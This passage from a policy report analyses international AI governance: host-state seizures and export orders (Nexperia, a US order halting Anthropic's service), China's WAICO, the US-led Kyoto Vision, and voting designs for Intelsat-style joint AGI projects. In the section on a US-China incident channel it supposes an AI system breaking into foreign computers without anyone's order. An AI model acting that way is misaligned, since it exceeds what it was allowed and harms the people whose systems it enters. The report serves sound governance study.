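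A legal order is also easy to withdraw, so a host may lose less from a failed order than from a failed raid. In the earlier invented example (sole control worth 100, penalties 20, the joint project 50), a host with a 0.5 chance of success would not attempt a raid if failure would end the project. But suppose the host issues an order and, if the other members retaliate effectively, suspends it and returns to a joint project now worth 45 to it. The order is then worth 0.5 × (100 − 20) + 0.5 × 45 = 62.5, which is more than 50, so the host would try it. To deter the host, a failed order would have to reduce the project's value to it by 30, from 50 to 20.

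The Nexperia case suggests that the damage from such orders may be large. The minister suspended his order after 50 days, but a year later the company was still split, and its two halves were fighting in the courts of two countries. The American order did much less lasting harm, since Anthropic could turn its servers back on. But it showed business customers abroad that they could lose a leading American model overnight, and some have probably arranged a substitute.

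The remedies were weak in both cases. According to *Goods Availability Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, anyone affected by the Dutch order could object and go to court, and the Act provides for compensation, set by a special commission if the minister and the owner cannot agree. Wingtech has also raised the possibility of a claim under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. Such claims can lead to compensation, usually after years, but are unlikely to restore control. Anthropic could have applied for licences or sued, but bargaining was faster.

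### What retaliation achieved

China's export controls put heavy pressure on the Netherlands because Nexperia's European wafers were of little use until Asian factories had finished them. The minister suspended his order 46 days after the controls began. But the retaliation did not restore Wingtech's votes, because a court controlled them and the minister could not instruct the court. A host government with independent courts can sincerely tell a rival that it cannot reverse a judge's decision, but the rival may take this as an excuse.

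The division of work in Nexperia resembles the balance that the American consultants of 1946 wanted for atomic plants. Each side had something the other needed, which made the intervention expensive but did not prevent it. The Dutch government may have underestimated how fast China would respond, or may have thought that losing the European factories would be worse.

The users of Fable 5 could not put similar pressure on the government that gave the order. They could switch to other AI companies, but that would have hurt Anthropic more than the government. In an AI project whose members supplied chips, electricity or staff, a member that was cut off could withhold its contribution, as China withheld finished chips, but a member that only paid a subscription could do little except stop paying.

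### What a treaty might have changed

Nexperia and Anthropic are companies, so each was fully subject to the law of its home state. An international organisation would normally have immunities, like those that protect the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan. If Nexperia had been an international organisation with similar immunities, the Dutch order would have broken a treaty, and the Enterprise Chamber would probably have had no jurisdiction.

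That would have left nobody in the Netherlands able to stop a director from stripping the organisation of its assets. If the accusations against Zhang are true, immunity would have protected him. A project that wants its host not to intervene must be able to police itself. It could have an inspector whom the director cannot dismiss and a council that can suspend the director within days. Otherwise the host can claim, sometimes correctly, that it must act because no one else will.

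Whether a project's immunities would protect it from an order like the American one would depend on their exact wording. The ITER Agreement leaves members' export controls in force, so an AI project with the same terms would have had to obey Lutnick's letter. The fuel bank's exemption from export bans is better, but it protects property, and answering a foreign user's question transfers no property. A treaty would have to exempt the use of the project's models by every member and by staff of every nationality. It would also have to cover the project's suppliers, because the host could otherwise give orders to a company that rents servers to the project.

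The United States might not sign such a treaty without an exception for national security. If the host alone decided when it applied, the exception would cover both the Dutch and the American orders, and the immunity would give a rival little protection. The treaty could let the host stop a dangerous model at once, but only for a few days unless the project's council agreed to extend the halt. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to show the other members in June the evidence that Anthropic received only verbally. He could reasonably object to showing Beijing a working method for getting round a model's safeguards. A few experts cleared by several members could examine the evidence for the council, though choosing them would raise the same difficulties as before.

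A second condition could be that any halt must apply equally to the host, including its government and armed forces. A host that also lost access would have less reason to exaggerate a danger, and its rivals could check whether access returned to all members on the same day. The rule would not prevent abuse, because a host with a strong model of its own might be glad to shut down the joint one.

Treaty terms would work differently in the two countries. Dutch courts can set aside a national law that conflicts with a binding treaty. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, so Congress could lawfully order at home something the United States had promised other countries not to do. A project based in the United States could still give Washington more reason to avoid such a breach, because it would be breaking its word to every member, whereas in June it had to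 settle only with one American company.

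## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the rival American initiatives

An international AI project would need the trust of both China and the United States, and in 2026 each launched an AI initiative. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body based in Shanghai, which 38 countries had signed up to by November. The United States led a declaration on the use of AI in science, which 16 other countries endorsed in October. Neither initiative builds advanced models, but they show which governments will join an AI venture sponsored by a great power. In September the two powers also agreed to hold talks.

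### What the Shanghai agreement covers

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a response to developing countries that wanted help closing the gap in digital technology. Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had formally announced it would join before 29 signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the 2026 conference opened.

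China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the United Nations Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep the technology's development beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together, and supporting open-source development. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) adds that WAICO will help members align their national AI strategies, run joint research and teaching projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine.

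None of this work requires a large data centre or secret model weights. If China seized WAICO, it would gain some offices, staff and documents, so by the earlier inequality for seizure, even small penalties would deter it. Fear of seizure therefore doesn't explain well why any government would stay out.

The summaries by the Chinese ministry and RCC leave out the clauses a rival would look for first, which cover WAICO's governing bodies, voting rules, budget, secretariat, immunities and the number of ratifications it needs. According to Klerk.ru, Russia's Foreign Ministry has published the agreement itself. If China pays most of the budget, WAICO could come to depend on its host, as the institute at Dubna depends on Russia. If votes also follow contributions, China could control most decisions, whereas with equal votes it would have to persuade many small states.

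China is also the agreement's depositary, which means it keeps the original treaty and receives notices from the members. The job is mostly clerical, and the UN Secretary-General does it for hundreds of treaties. China would have given up almost nothing by letting him do it for this one, and that would have put a little distance between WAICO and its host.

### Ratification and the first summit

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily (2026). Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that China was the first country to ratify and that this showed its sincerity and firm commitment (Yicai, 2026). A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily* (2026) made the same point and said that AI governance could not wait.

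A distrustful rival would see China's ratification as weak evidence of sincerity, because China gave up little by ratifying a treaty that puts the headquarters on its own territory. A clause that let the other members move the headquarters by a two-thirds vote, as CERN's members can, would be better evidence.

Russia's government had accepted the agreement by 18 November, according to the state broadcaster Vesti (2026). Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it and may have confused the two dates. Guo spoke that month of getting WAICO running as future work, so the organization was still being built.

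Members had nevertheless held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* quotes an Iranian official saying that some members liked the idea. Another Iranian official called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to AI models and computing power, and warned against "unilateral coercive measures", a common term for American sanctions. He also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in their war against Iran, and linked this to the deaths of 168 pupils at a school.

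If WAICO offered its members compute and models, it would come much closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed. The machines would probably be Chinese and might be located in China, so members would have to consider what China could switch off.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The founding members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Six of the 29 were post-Soviet states. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total was 38, about a fifth of the UN's members.

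No G7 or EU country signed in July, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Many of the governments that did not sign were probably still willing to attend the conference that followed, which drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

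China's role as host is the most obvious explanation for this pattern. China proposed WAICO, houses it, holds its treaty, was the first to ratify that treaty, and hosted the first summit in Beijing. An American official could reasonably conclude that WAICO is a Chinese institution with foreign members.

The United States also objects to AI bodies that China does not host. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve a panel of 40 experts to study AI's risks and effects, over strong objections from the United States. The panel would not govern AI, and the UN has its headquarters in New York. Washington would therefore probably have stayed out of WAICO even if the organization had been based in Geneva.

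The overwhelming majority in the same Assembly vote must have included many other states that did not sign in Shanghai, so those states accepted a worldwide body on AI in principle. They more likely objected to China's sponsorship or worried about how Washington would react. These two motives are hard to separate because no one has offered the same organisation with a different sponsor. Some governments may also have seen too little benefit in signing.

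Alliances predict who stayed out of WAICO better than who signed. Japan and the NATO members of the EU depend on the United States for their defence, and all of them stayed out. But few of WAICO's members are formal allies of China. Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan deal with both powers, and hosting by a great power did not stop them from signing. They can expect training, technology and contacts from China, whose core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Signing has also committed them to little so far.

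Russia's membership is the best evidence that one great power will join a body that another hosts. It sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Putin, to sign. Russia had reason to like the membership, because the European states that ended its cooperation with CERN have no vote in WAICO. It also relies on China much more than it did before 2022, so its consent is weak evidence of what Washington would accept. The United States now faces a version of the problem the Soviet Union faced in 1946, since it would enter WAICO as one member among dozens that China had gathered.

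American absence probably makes WAICO less neutral over time. No American delegate was at the Beijing summit to answer Iran's accusation, and no G7 country was there to amend the proposals. If the organisation agrees technical standards without them, these will tend to suit Chinese companies, and Washington will have better grounds for distrust than it had in July. The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any authority over its members. Standards are a likely way to do this, because a ministry that has bought AI systems built to one standard will find it expensive to switch to a supplier that uses another.

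### What the Secretary-General's support is worth

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that President Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023. He also said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

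Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, had good reason to quote his warmest words, but he did show real support by attending. He can fairly say that most countries have little influence over AI. That does not mean he thinks Shanghai is the right place for the headquarters or that the UN will supervise the organisation. Although WAICO's members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, the organisation is a separate body with its own treaty.

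His support could reassure a small state that worries about joining a Chinese venture. It is unlikely to reassure Washington, which had objected to a panel he set up. If a great power distrusts the UN on AI, UN support cannot make a project look neutral to it.

### The Kyoto Vision

Governments endorsed the American-led declaration, the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, at an annual science forum in Kyoto, and the White House announced it on 4 October 2026. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, led the effort. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists the 16 other countries as Britain, Germany, Italy, Poland, Greece, Bulgaria and Cyprus in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates in Asia; and Argentina, Chile and New Zealand. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for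 AI in general.

In the text, the governments favour funding science in more varied ways, such as through prizes, quick grants and long awards, and studying which methods work. They promise more support and freedom for promising young researchers. They also pledge to widen researchers' access to AI tools, scientific data, computing infrastructure and experimental facilities.

The computing pledge is vague. According to IANS, each government promises to widen access for researchers, but the report mentions no shared data centre, funding or number of chips. A government could keep the promise by buying machines for its own universities. The pledge, as reported, does not commit the United States to give scientists in Chile or Kazakhstan access, and the order to Anthropic in June had shown how quickly the US government could cut off foreign users of an American model.

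The Kyoto Vision has no host and no machines, so China could hardly call it a front that a host might seize. But China could call it a campaign for American technology. Kratsios said that AI would be the greatest force in history for democratising research, and that under Trump the United States was "leading that charge". Countries that want advanced computing for their scientists will mostly buy it from American or Chinese companies.

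At least eight of the 16 other countries are American allies by treaty, through NATO or agreements with Japan and South Korea. But the list does not include France and Canada, both G7 members, or most EU states. Absence from this list means less than absence from WAICO, since a government may simply not have sent a minister to Kyoto. India did not endorse the declaration either. The United States did not get every ally to endorse even a harmless document on science, so an alliance alone would not guarantee that a country joins a project.

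Indonesia and Kazakhstan belong to both initiatives, which suggests that many governments don't see the two as rival camps and will take what each sponsor offers. Accepting help from both will be harder if either sponsor begins to attach conditions, such as refusing chips to a country that uses the other's models.

### What the two governments want from each other

After Trump and Xi met in late September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet with two items about AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. One was a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November. The other was a channel for the two governments to communicate about serious AI incidents. Some people compared it to the Cold War's "red telephone", and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had focused on it in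 talks with Chinese officials the weekend before.

The American request is thus quite narrow. Washington wants to be able to reach Beijing when something goes wrong, but otherwise intends to win the AI race. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in that race. Berkowitz adds that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

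Beijing's public demands are broader. Xi opened the July conference by calling for a "just and equitable" system of AI governance and warning against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times described as a rebuke of American policy. He was most likely referring to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese officials also say, correctly, that developing countries have too little voice in AI governance. This argument serves China's interests, because most of those countries are not American allies.

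An incident channel would help even governments that distrust each other. Suppose an AI system run by an American company broke into Chinese computers without anyone's order. Washington could tell Beijing within minutes, before Beijing decided how to respond. But Washington would send the same message if it had ordered the attack, so Beijing would need evidence it could check. It might watch whether the intrusion stopped at the promised time, or ask for records of the system's instructions. The channel therefore helps only if the two sides agree in advance what evidence each will show.

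### Whether either wants a joint project

Neither power's plans include building AI with the other. The September agreement provides for talks and warnings, and both governments would keep their own companies, chips and models. WAICO is open to new members, and China says it wants more, but the functions that RCC and Klerk.ru describe do not include joint development of advanced models. The Kyoto Vision supports research in each country.

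Two powers may both prefer to go on alone if each thinks it will probably win the race. Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and each power puts its own chance of winning at 0.6. Each then values its own programme at 60. A joint project that split the same 100 equally would give each only 50, so both refuse. At least one estimate must be too high, because together they add up to more than 1, but each power sees only its own.

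Shared fear of the technology could lead both governments to prefer a joint project. If both believed that racing carried a 25% risk of a disaster that left them with nothing, and that a joint project would avoid it, going alone would be worth 0.75 × 60 = 45, less than the project. The break-even risk in this example is one in six. Regular talks about risks can help the two governments reach similar estimates, so the dialogue could matter for a joint project even though that is not its purpose.

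Agreement about who is ahead would help less than one might expect. If both put the American chance at 0.7 and the Chinese chance at 0.3, a project would have to give the United States about 70 of the 100 to satisfy them. Beijing might accept that split as an accurate reflection of its weakness. But most outsiders would see the project as American property, and Beijing would want to renegotiate as soon as it caught up.

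The two powers could also cooperate without a common laboratory, as CERN and Dubna did during the Cold War. They might exchange methods for testing whether a model is dangerous, with each side running the tests on its own models. Neither would have to trust a host, though each would have to rely on the results the other reported.

If Washington and Beijing did want shared machines, the natural host would be a country on good terms with both, such as Kazakhstan. It has signed the Shanghai agreement and endorsed the Kyoto Vision, and it hosts the nuclear fuel bank. President Tokayev also praised China's leadership at the July conference. But most of Kazakhstan's routes to the outside world, for both data and uranium, run through Russia or China. Washington would probably see a data centre there as within Beijing's reach, while Beijing would worry about the American chips inside it.

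## Intelsat and the AI projects modelled on it and on CERN: who holds the votes

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on where to host a joint AI project, its members would still have to agree on how to run it. A rival invited to join would look at how the votes were divided and which decisions it could block. The most detailed voting rules come from a January 2026 proposal modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global communications satellite system.

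### How Intelsat divided its votes

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested landing on the Moon and building a global satellite system, a field in which the country already led. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought, the government wanted the satellite system to reach developing countries before communism took hold there, to spread American culture, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building one that served only rich countries.

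In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a satellite communications system with other countries. Telecommunications companies owned half of its shares and the public owned the other half, and the President appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded Intelsat under an interim agreement. COMSAT managed Intelsat's satellites and had ordered the first one before the agreement was signed.

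Members paid for Intelsat and voted in proportion to their expected use of it, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with about 61% of the votes, the Europeans had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them.

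Forethought's figure of 60.1% for the American share does not fit the rest of its account. Newcomers could receive at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, which was supposed to keep the United States above 50.5% permanently. A starting share of 61% could have fallen only to 50.6% (61 × 0.83), whereas 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, below a majority.

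Fourteen kinds of important decision at Intelsat needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European state had to agree. For the budget, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a decision, but the United States could then go ahead with its three other partners. On the remaining important matters, a united Europe could block a decision, at least at first. If newcomers had taken up their full 17%, they could have supplied the extra 12.5% without any European vote.

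In practice Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a group instead. They gained a say in the system, a return on their investment, and free access to its inventions and technical data.

### Why the Soviet Union stayed out

Within a month of the 1962 act, the American government had decided not to negotiate through the United Nations. It feared that the Soviet Union would delay the talks, and it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. The Soviet Union had little need for an international system because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. In 1971 it set up a rival network, Intersputnik, which stayed small.

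This history suggests weak Soviet interest more than a formal refusal, and the voting rules gave Moscow no reason to be more interested. As a latecomer, the Soviet Union would have shared 17% of the votes with all the other latecomers. The United States would have had a guaranteed majority, and an American company would have managed the satellites.

Intelsat succeeded without the Soviet Union. It covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade. Its success is good evidence that American allies will accept a junior share for some years, but it provides little evidence about how to win over a rival. The United States could ignore the Soviet absence because Intersputnik was never a serious competitor. China already builds advanced AI models, so its absence from an AI project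 would be a much bigger problem for the members.

### The 40% cap

The interim agreement committed the members to negotiate a permanent one. European governments wanted this because they expected the American lead to shrink. American negotiators accepted it in exchange for early control, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The choices they cared about most came early, including the choice to use high orbits in which a satellite stays above the same point on the Earth, so that poor countries could use cheap ground stations.

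Intelsat's permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped each member at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, which affected only the United States. COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. A new assembly gave each member state one vote, while a smaller board, whose seats depended on members' shares, ran daily business. With 40%, the United States could still block any decision that needed two thirds of the weighted vote, but it could no longer pass a decision alone.

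The United States thus gave up its majority roughly on the schedule it had accepted. But even with its satellites, it needed other countries to build ground stations, or let American companies build them, and to agree on which radio frequencies to reserve for space.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. He presents the proposal as work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and only tentatively favours having a joint project.

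The project's nine founders would be the United States and eight of its allies. Five of the nine, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise, and members would need its permission for any very large run of their own.

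Members would vote in proportion to their equity, meaning their share of the investment. The United States would have 52%, and the eight other founders would together have 15%. Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, half divided equally among them and half by population. To be in good standing, a country must not attack members, for example through cyberattacks, or train very large models without permission. The project would sell the last 23% in stages to other states, companies and individuals, but only states could vote. Countries not in good standing would lose all trade in AI.

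MacAskill lists his aims in rough order of importance. The first is political feasibility, which he thinks depends mainly on the US government finding the project in its interest. The second is at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that the developers can slow down at dangerous moments. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling AI that far exceeds human ability, to give outsiders benefits that weaken their motive to steal the models or race ahead, and to avoid making major decisions permanent.

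Neutrality between great powers is not on the list, though benefits for outsiders serve a related purpose. MacAskill chose the founders for speed, trust and power over chips, and admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, but does not make China a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse.

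His safeguards are mainly meant to protect the allies from the United States. He argues that each member of a coalition will fear the others and demand checks on their power, so a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. This is a reasonable argument for Britain or Japan to join, but Beijing would worry that the nine founders agree with one another.

### Counting the votes

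If states buy all the equity on sale, every share carries a vote. With 52% of the votes, the United States can pass any ordinary decision alone. MacAskill defends this arrangement as quicker and as the only one Washington is likely to accept.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, including the choice of company, the values the AI must follow, when to release a model, whom to refuse as a member, and changes to the treaty. The founders hold 67%, just over the threshold, so if they stay united they can pass a major decision even if every other member votes against it. The United States can block a major decision by itself.

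Suppose China buys the whole 23%. If every country is in good standing, China also gets about 0.03% from the half of the reserved shares that countries divide equally and, with about 17% of the world's people, about 0.85% from the other half. Its total is about 24%, short of the 33.4% it would need to block a major decision. Even if every other non-founder voted with it, they would have only 33% together, so China could block a major decision only with the help of at least one American ally.

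Companies cannot vote, so if they bought the 23%, the United States would have 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds threshold alone. It would reach two-thirds once companies and individuals had bought 22% of the equity. It would also have a two-thirds majority from the first day if unsold shares carried no votes, as is normal in companies, because the 23% would go on sale only in stages.

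MacAskill's summary of the proposal guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the eight allied founders. The draft treaty in his appendix omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, since he says he wants meaningful limits on American power. But if companies are the buyers, the draft would let the United States change the treaty's terms or strip another country of its good standing without any foreign votes.

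China might still want to invest. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a 23% share of a project that size would cost about $230 billion. China would get a share of the profits, a seat on the board of governors (as would every state with more than 1% of the investment), and the right to buy advanced chips, which may be the most valuable part of the offer. In return, it would need the project's permission to train its own largest models. After China had given up its independent programme, the founders could take away these benefits by a two-thirds vote.

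The proposal also copies Intelsat's interim stage. Permanent arrangements would replace the first treaty within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. The United States renegotiated Intelsat as its lead in satellites was shrinking, but after five years with a majority in an AGI project, it might no longer need its partners. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. A rival would be safer if a cap on the American vote took effect on a fixed date, before anyone had built AGI.

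### Other ways to divide the votes

Giving each state one vote, as CERN does, would remove the American majority, but the balance of votes would depend on who joined. Suppose the members were the 38 countries that had signed China's Shanghai agreement by November 2026 and the 17 behind the American-led Kyoto Vision. Since Indonesia and Kazakhstan belong to both, there would be 53 members, and a two-thirds majority would need 36 votes. The other 36 Shanghai signatories could supply exactly that number. They would not always vote together, but when they did, they could overrule Washington on any major decision.

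Intelsat's 40% cap could work with MacAskill's shares if the 12% that the United States lost went to the other members in proportion to their holdings. The United States could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone, though it and its allies would together hold almost 59%. China would hold almost 30% if it bought all the equity on sale. It still could not block a major decision alone, but it would need only another 3.5%, which neutral states might provide.

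Another option is to keep the equity split and raise the threshold for a few decisions to 80%. Any state with more than 20% could then block those decisions, including China if it bought most of the 23%. The United States would keep its majority for everything else. This may be the easiest concession for Washington to accept, because it could apply only to the decisions a rival fears most, such as military use, changes to the treaty and the loss of good standing.

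The most even division would give each of the two powers 34%, enough for either to block a two-thirds decision. If the other American allies kept their 15%, the remaining, neutral states would have 17%. The United States and its allies would have 49% and would need a little neutral support for ordinary decisions, while China would need almost all the neutral votes. The two powers together would have 68%, so they could pass any major decision without other members' support. Smaller members might dislike this as much as they would dislike an American majority.

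The table compares these arrangements. Companies buy the 23% in the second row, and China buys it in the first, third and fourth. The last two columns show whether the United States can pass ordinary decisions alone and whether China can block major ones alone.

| Arrangement | United States | Eight other founders | China | All other states | US passes alone? | China blocks alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
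| MacAskill's shares, two-thirds rule | 52% | 15% | 24% | 9% | Yes | No |
| Companies buy the 23% | 67.5% | 19.5% | 1% | 12% | Yes | No |
| 40% cap | 40% | 19% | 30% | 11% | No | No |
| MacAskill's shares, 80% rule | 52% | 15% | 24% | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| 34% for each power | 34% | 15% | 34% | 17% | No | Yes |

Equal blocking rights risk deadlock. If two powers would each independently approve 80% of proposals, 64% would pass (0.8 × 0.8). MacAskill gives stalemate in the Security Council as one reason to prefer his project to a UN-led one.

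The harm a deadlock does depends on the default outcome. If both powers must approve the release of a new model, a deadlock leaves it unreleased, which is tolerable for a dangerous technology, but if both must agree to stop a dangerous training run, a deadlock lets the run continue. A project could therefore let either power halt a run but require both to approve a release. It could also carry over last year's budget when members can't agree on a new one, so that neither power can cut off the project's funding.

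Giving both rivals blocking rights works only if neither gains from stalling the project. A member with a strong national programme could halt the joint project repeatedly while its own laboratories moved ahead. Blocking rights therefore make most sense if both rivals have agreed to do all their largest training runs in the joint project, and their compliance would need checking.

### MAGIC and the American-led partnership

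An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would give its project a stronger monopoly than MacAskill's would. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing. It would try to build safe models before more capable ones, and would share the benefits equitably among its members.

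The MAGIC proposal is closer than MacAskill's to what a rival would want on membership, leadership and location. Membership would be open to every country, the United States and China might lead the effort together, and the site would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules and set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the plan. They also expect security to limit who can do the most advanced research, so many members might help enforce the ban without seeing the work. Beijing could not judge the offer without knowing who would choose the researchers and who could order the release of a model.

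Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is much clearer about control. He imagines a partnership of the American government, its allies and leading Western companies, and compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies share the cost. He considers deciding by consensus, by one vote for each state, or by votes partly weighted by contributions, as at the IMF, but thinks all three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that Washington would decide and notify or consult the others, who could object or leave.

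Belfield rules out Chinese membership, arguing that the risk of espionage makes a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable. But he believes an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one. A US president planning a surprise attack would have to persuade allies and companies to go along with it, or hide it from them. A project with several members would also have to share information internally about when it was training models and with how much computing power, and could pass some of it to Beijing.

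The information would be useful, but the allies would be a weak restraint on the United States. Under Belfield's plan, the computing clusters would probably be on American soil, and American agencies would run their security. An ally that objected could withdraw its money and staff, but the clusters would remain. Allies that controlled something the project could not replace, such as the Dutch machines needed to make advanced chips, could do more. But they would have to oppose the United States in a crisis with China, when some of them would be relying on American protection.

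Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and ranks the allied project best on five, including legitimacy and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. MacAskill, who puts feasibility first, gives the allies more formal power than Belfield does. Since both plans depend on the consent of the United States, the disagreement suggests that nobody knows how much control it would give up.

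### The European plans and Brundage's coalition

Two reports from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, use the name "CERN for AI" for a mainly European project. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. They want Europe to catch up with the United States and China, depend less on foreign technology, and make AI that people can trust.

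The second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the first members be the EU countries, the other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of government representatives would decide strategy. Each member's voting power would depend partly on its investment, major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and the European Commission might have a tie-breaking seat. Full members could vote and use the most sensitive models, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work. Members could suspend or expel a state for serious misconduct.

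Despite its name, the plan has neither CERN's equal votes nor its general duty to publish. It would also rest on EU law instead of a new treaty, because treaties take years to negotiate. Petropoulos and colleagues reject the idea that the board should look neutral. They argue that AI is already political, and that a board of apparently neutral experts would invite governments to influence it in secret. This is a good point, since a rival can at least see whom a government representative works for, and it applies to any project that hopes to reassure a rival with a board of scientists.

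Neither great power would have a vote in the European project, so neither could use it directly against the other. But they would both see the project as neutral only if they both saw Europe as neutral. After Europe's role in cutting banks off from SWIFT, Moscow certainly would not, and Beijing would notice that many of the project's members are in NATO. The project's proposers do not claim that it would be neutral, since they are trying to strengthen Europe.

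In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests a more global version, a civilian project that answers to all of humanity instead of one country's citizens or a company's shareholders. It would begin with a few companies and countries and grow steadily. The members would work on security first, then on safety, and only then on much more powerful models.

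This order could help rivals trust one another, because joint work on secure chips and data centres gives nobody a dangerous model. A rival might join some of that work before anyone had agreed on voting rights. But Brundage does not say which countries would join or how they would make decisions, and the aim of being "accountable to all of humanity" still needs a voting rule. He also recognises that the National Security Agency could test the project's defences, but that its presence might make the project look like an arm of the American security services. It would probably look that way to Beijing, which may remember UNSCOM.

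### Selling shares instead of sharing control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a looser model, which he calls open global investment. Companies would continue to develop AGI under rules set by governments, investors worldwide could buy shares in them, and governments would take steps to reduce the risk of expropriation. This would need no new international laboratory and could begin with existing companies.

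Widespread shareholding would give foreigners part of the profits, so another country's success would hurt them less, but it would not give them much control. Wingtech owned Nexperia and lost its votes within about a week. Iran still owned its part of Eurodif when France stopped its dividends. A Chinese fund that owned a tenth of an American AI company would depend on American courts and officials in the same way, and the company would have to obey an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. The shares might still be worth having as compensation, but a government that feared for its security would want more than that.

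### Inspecting national projects instead

Governments could also leave AI development where it is and inspect it. Belfield describes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would check whether each country properly regulates its largest training runs and would promote research and access to AI. Companies would have to tell their governments before a large run, assess its risks, and submit the models to independent tests. Auditors might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a late answer could mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared run.

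Part of the case for inspection is that there are few sites and companies to watch. Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. He adds that each type of specialised nuclear equipment under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

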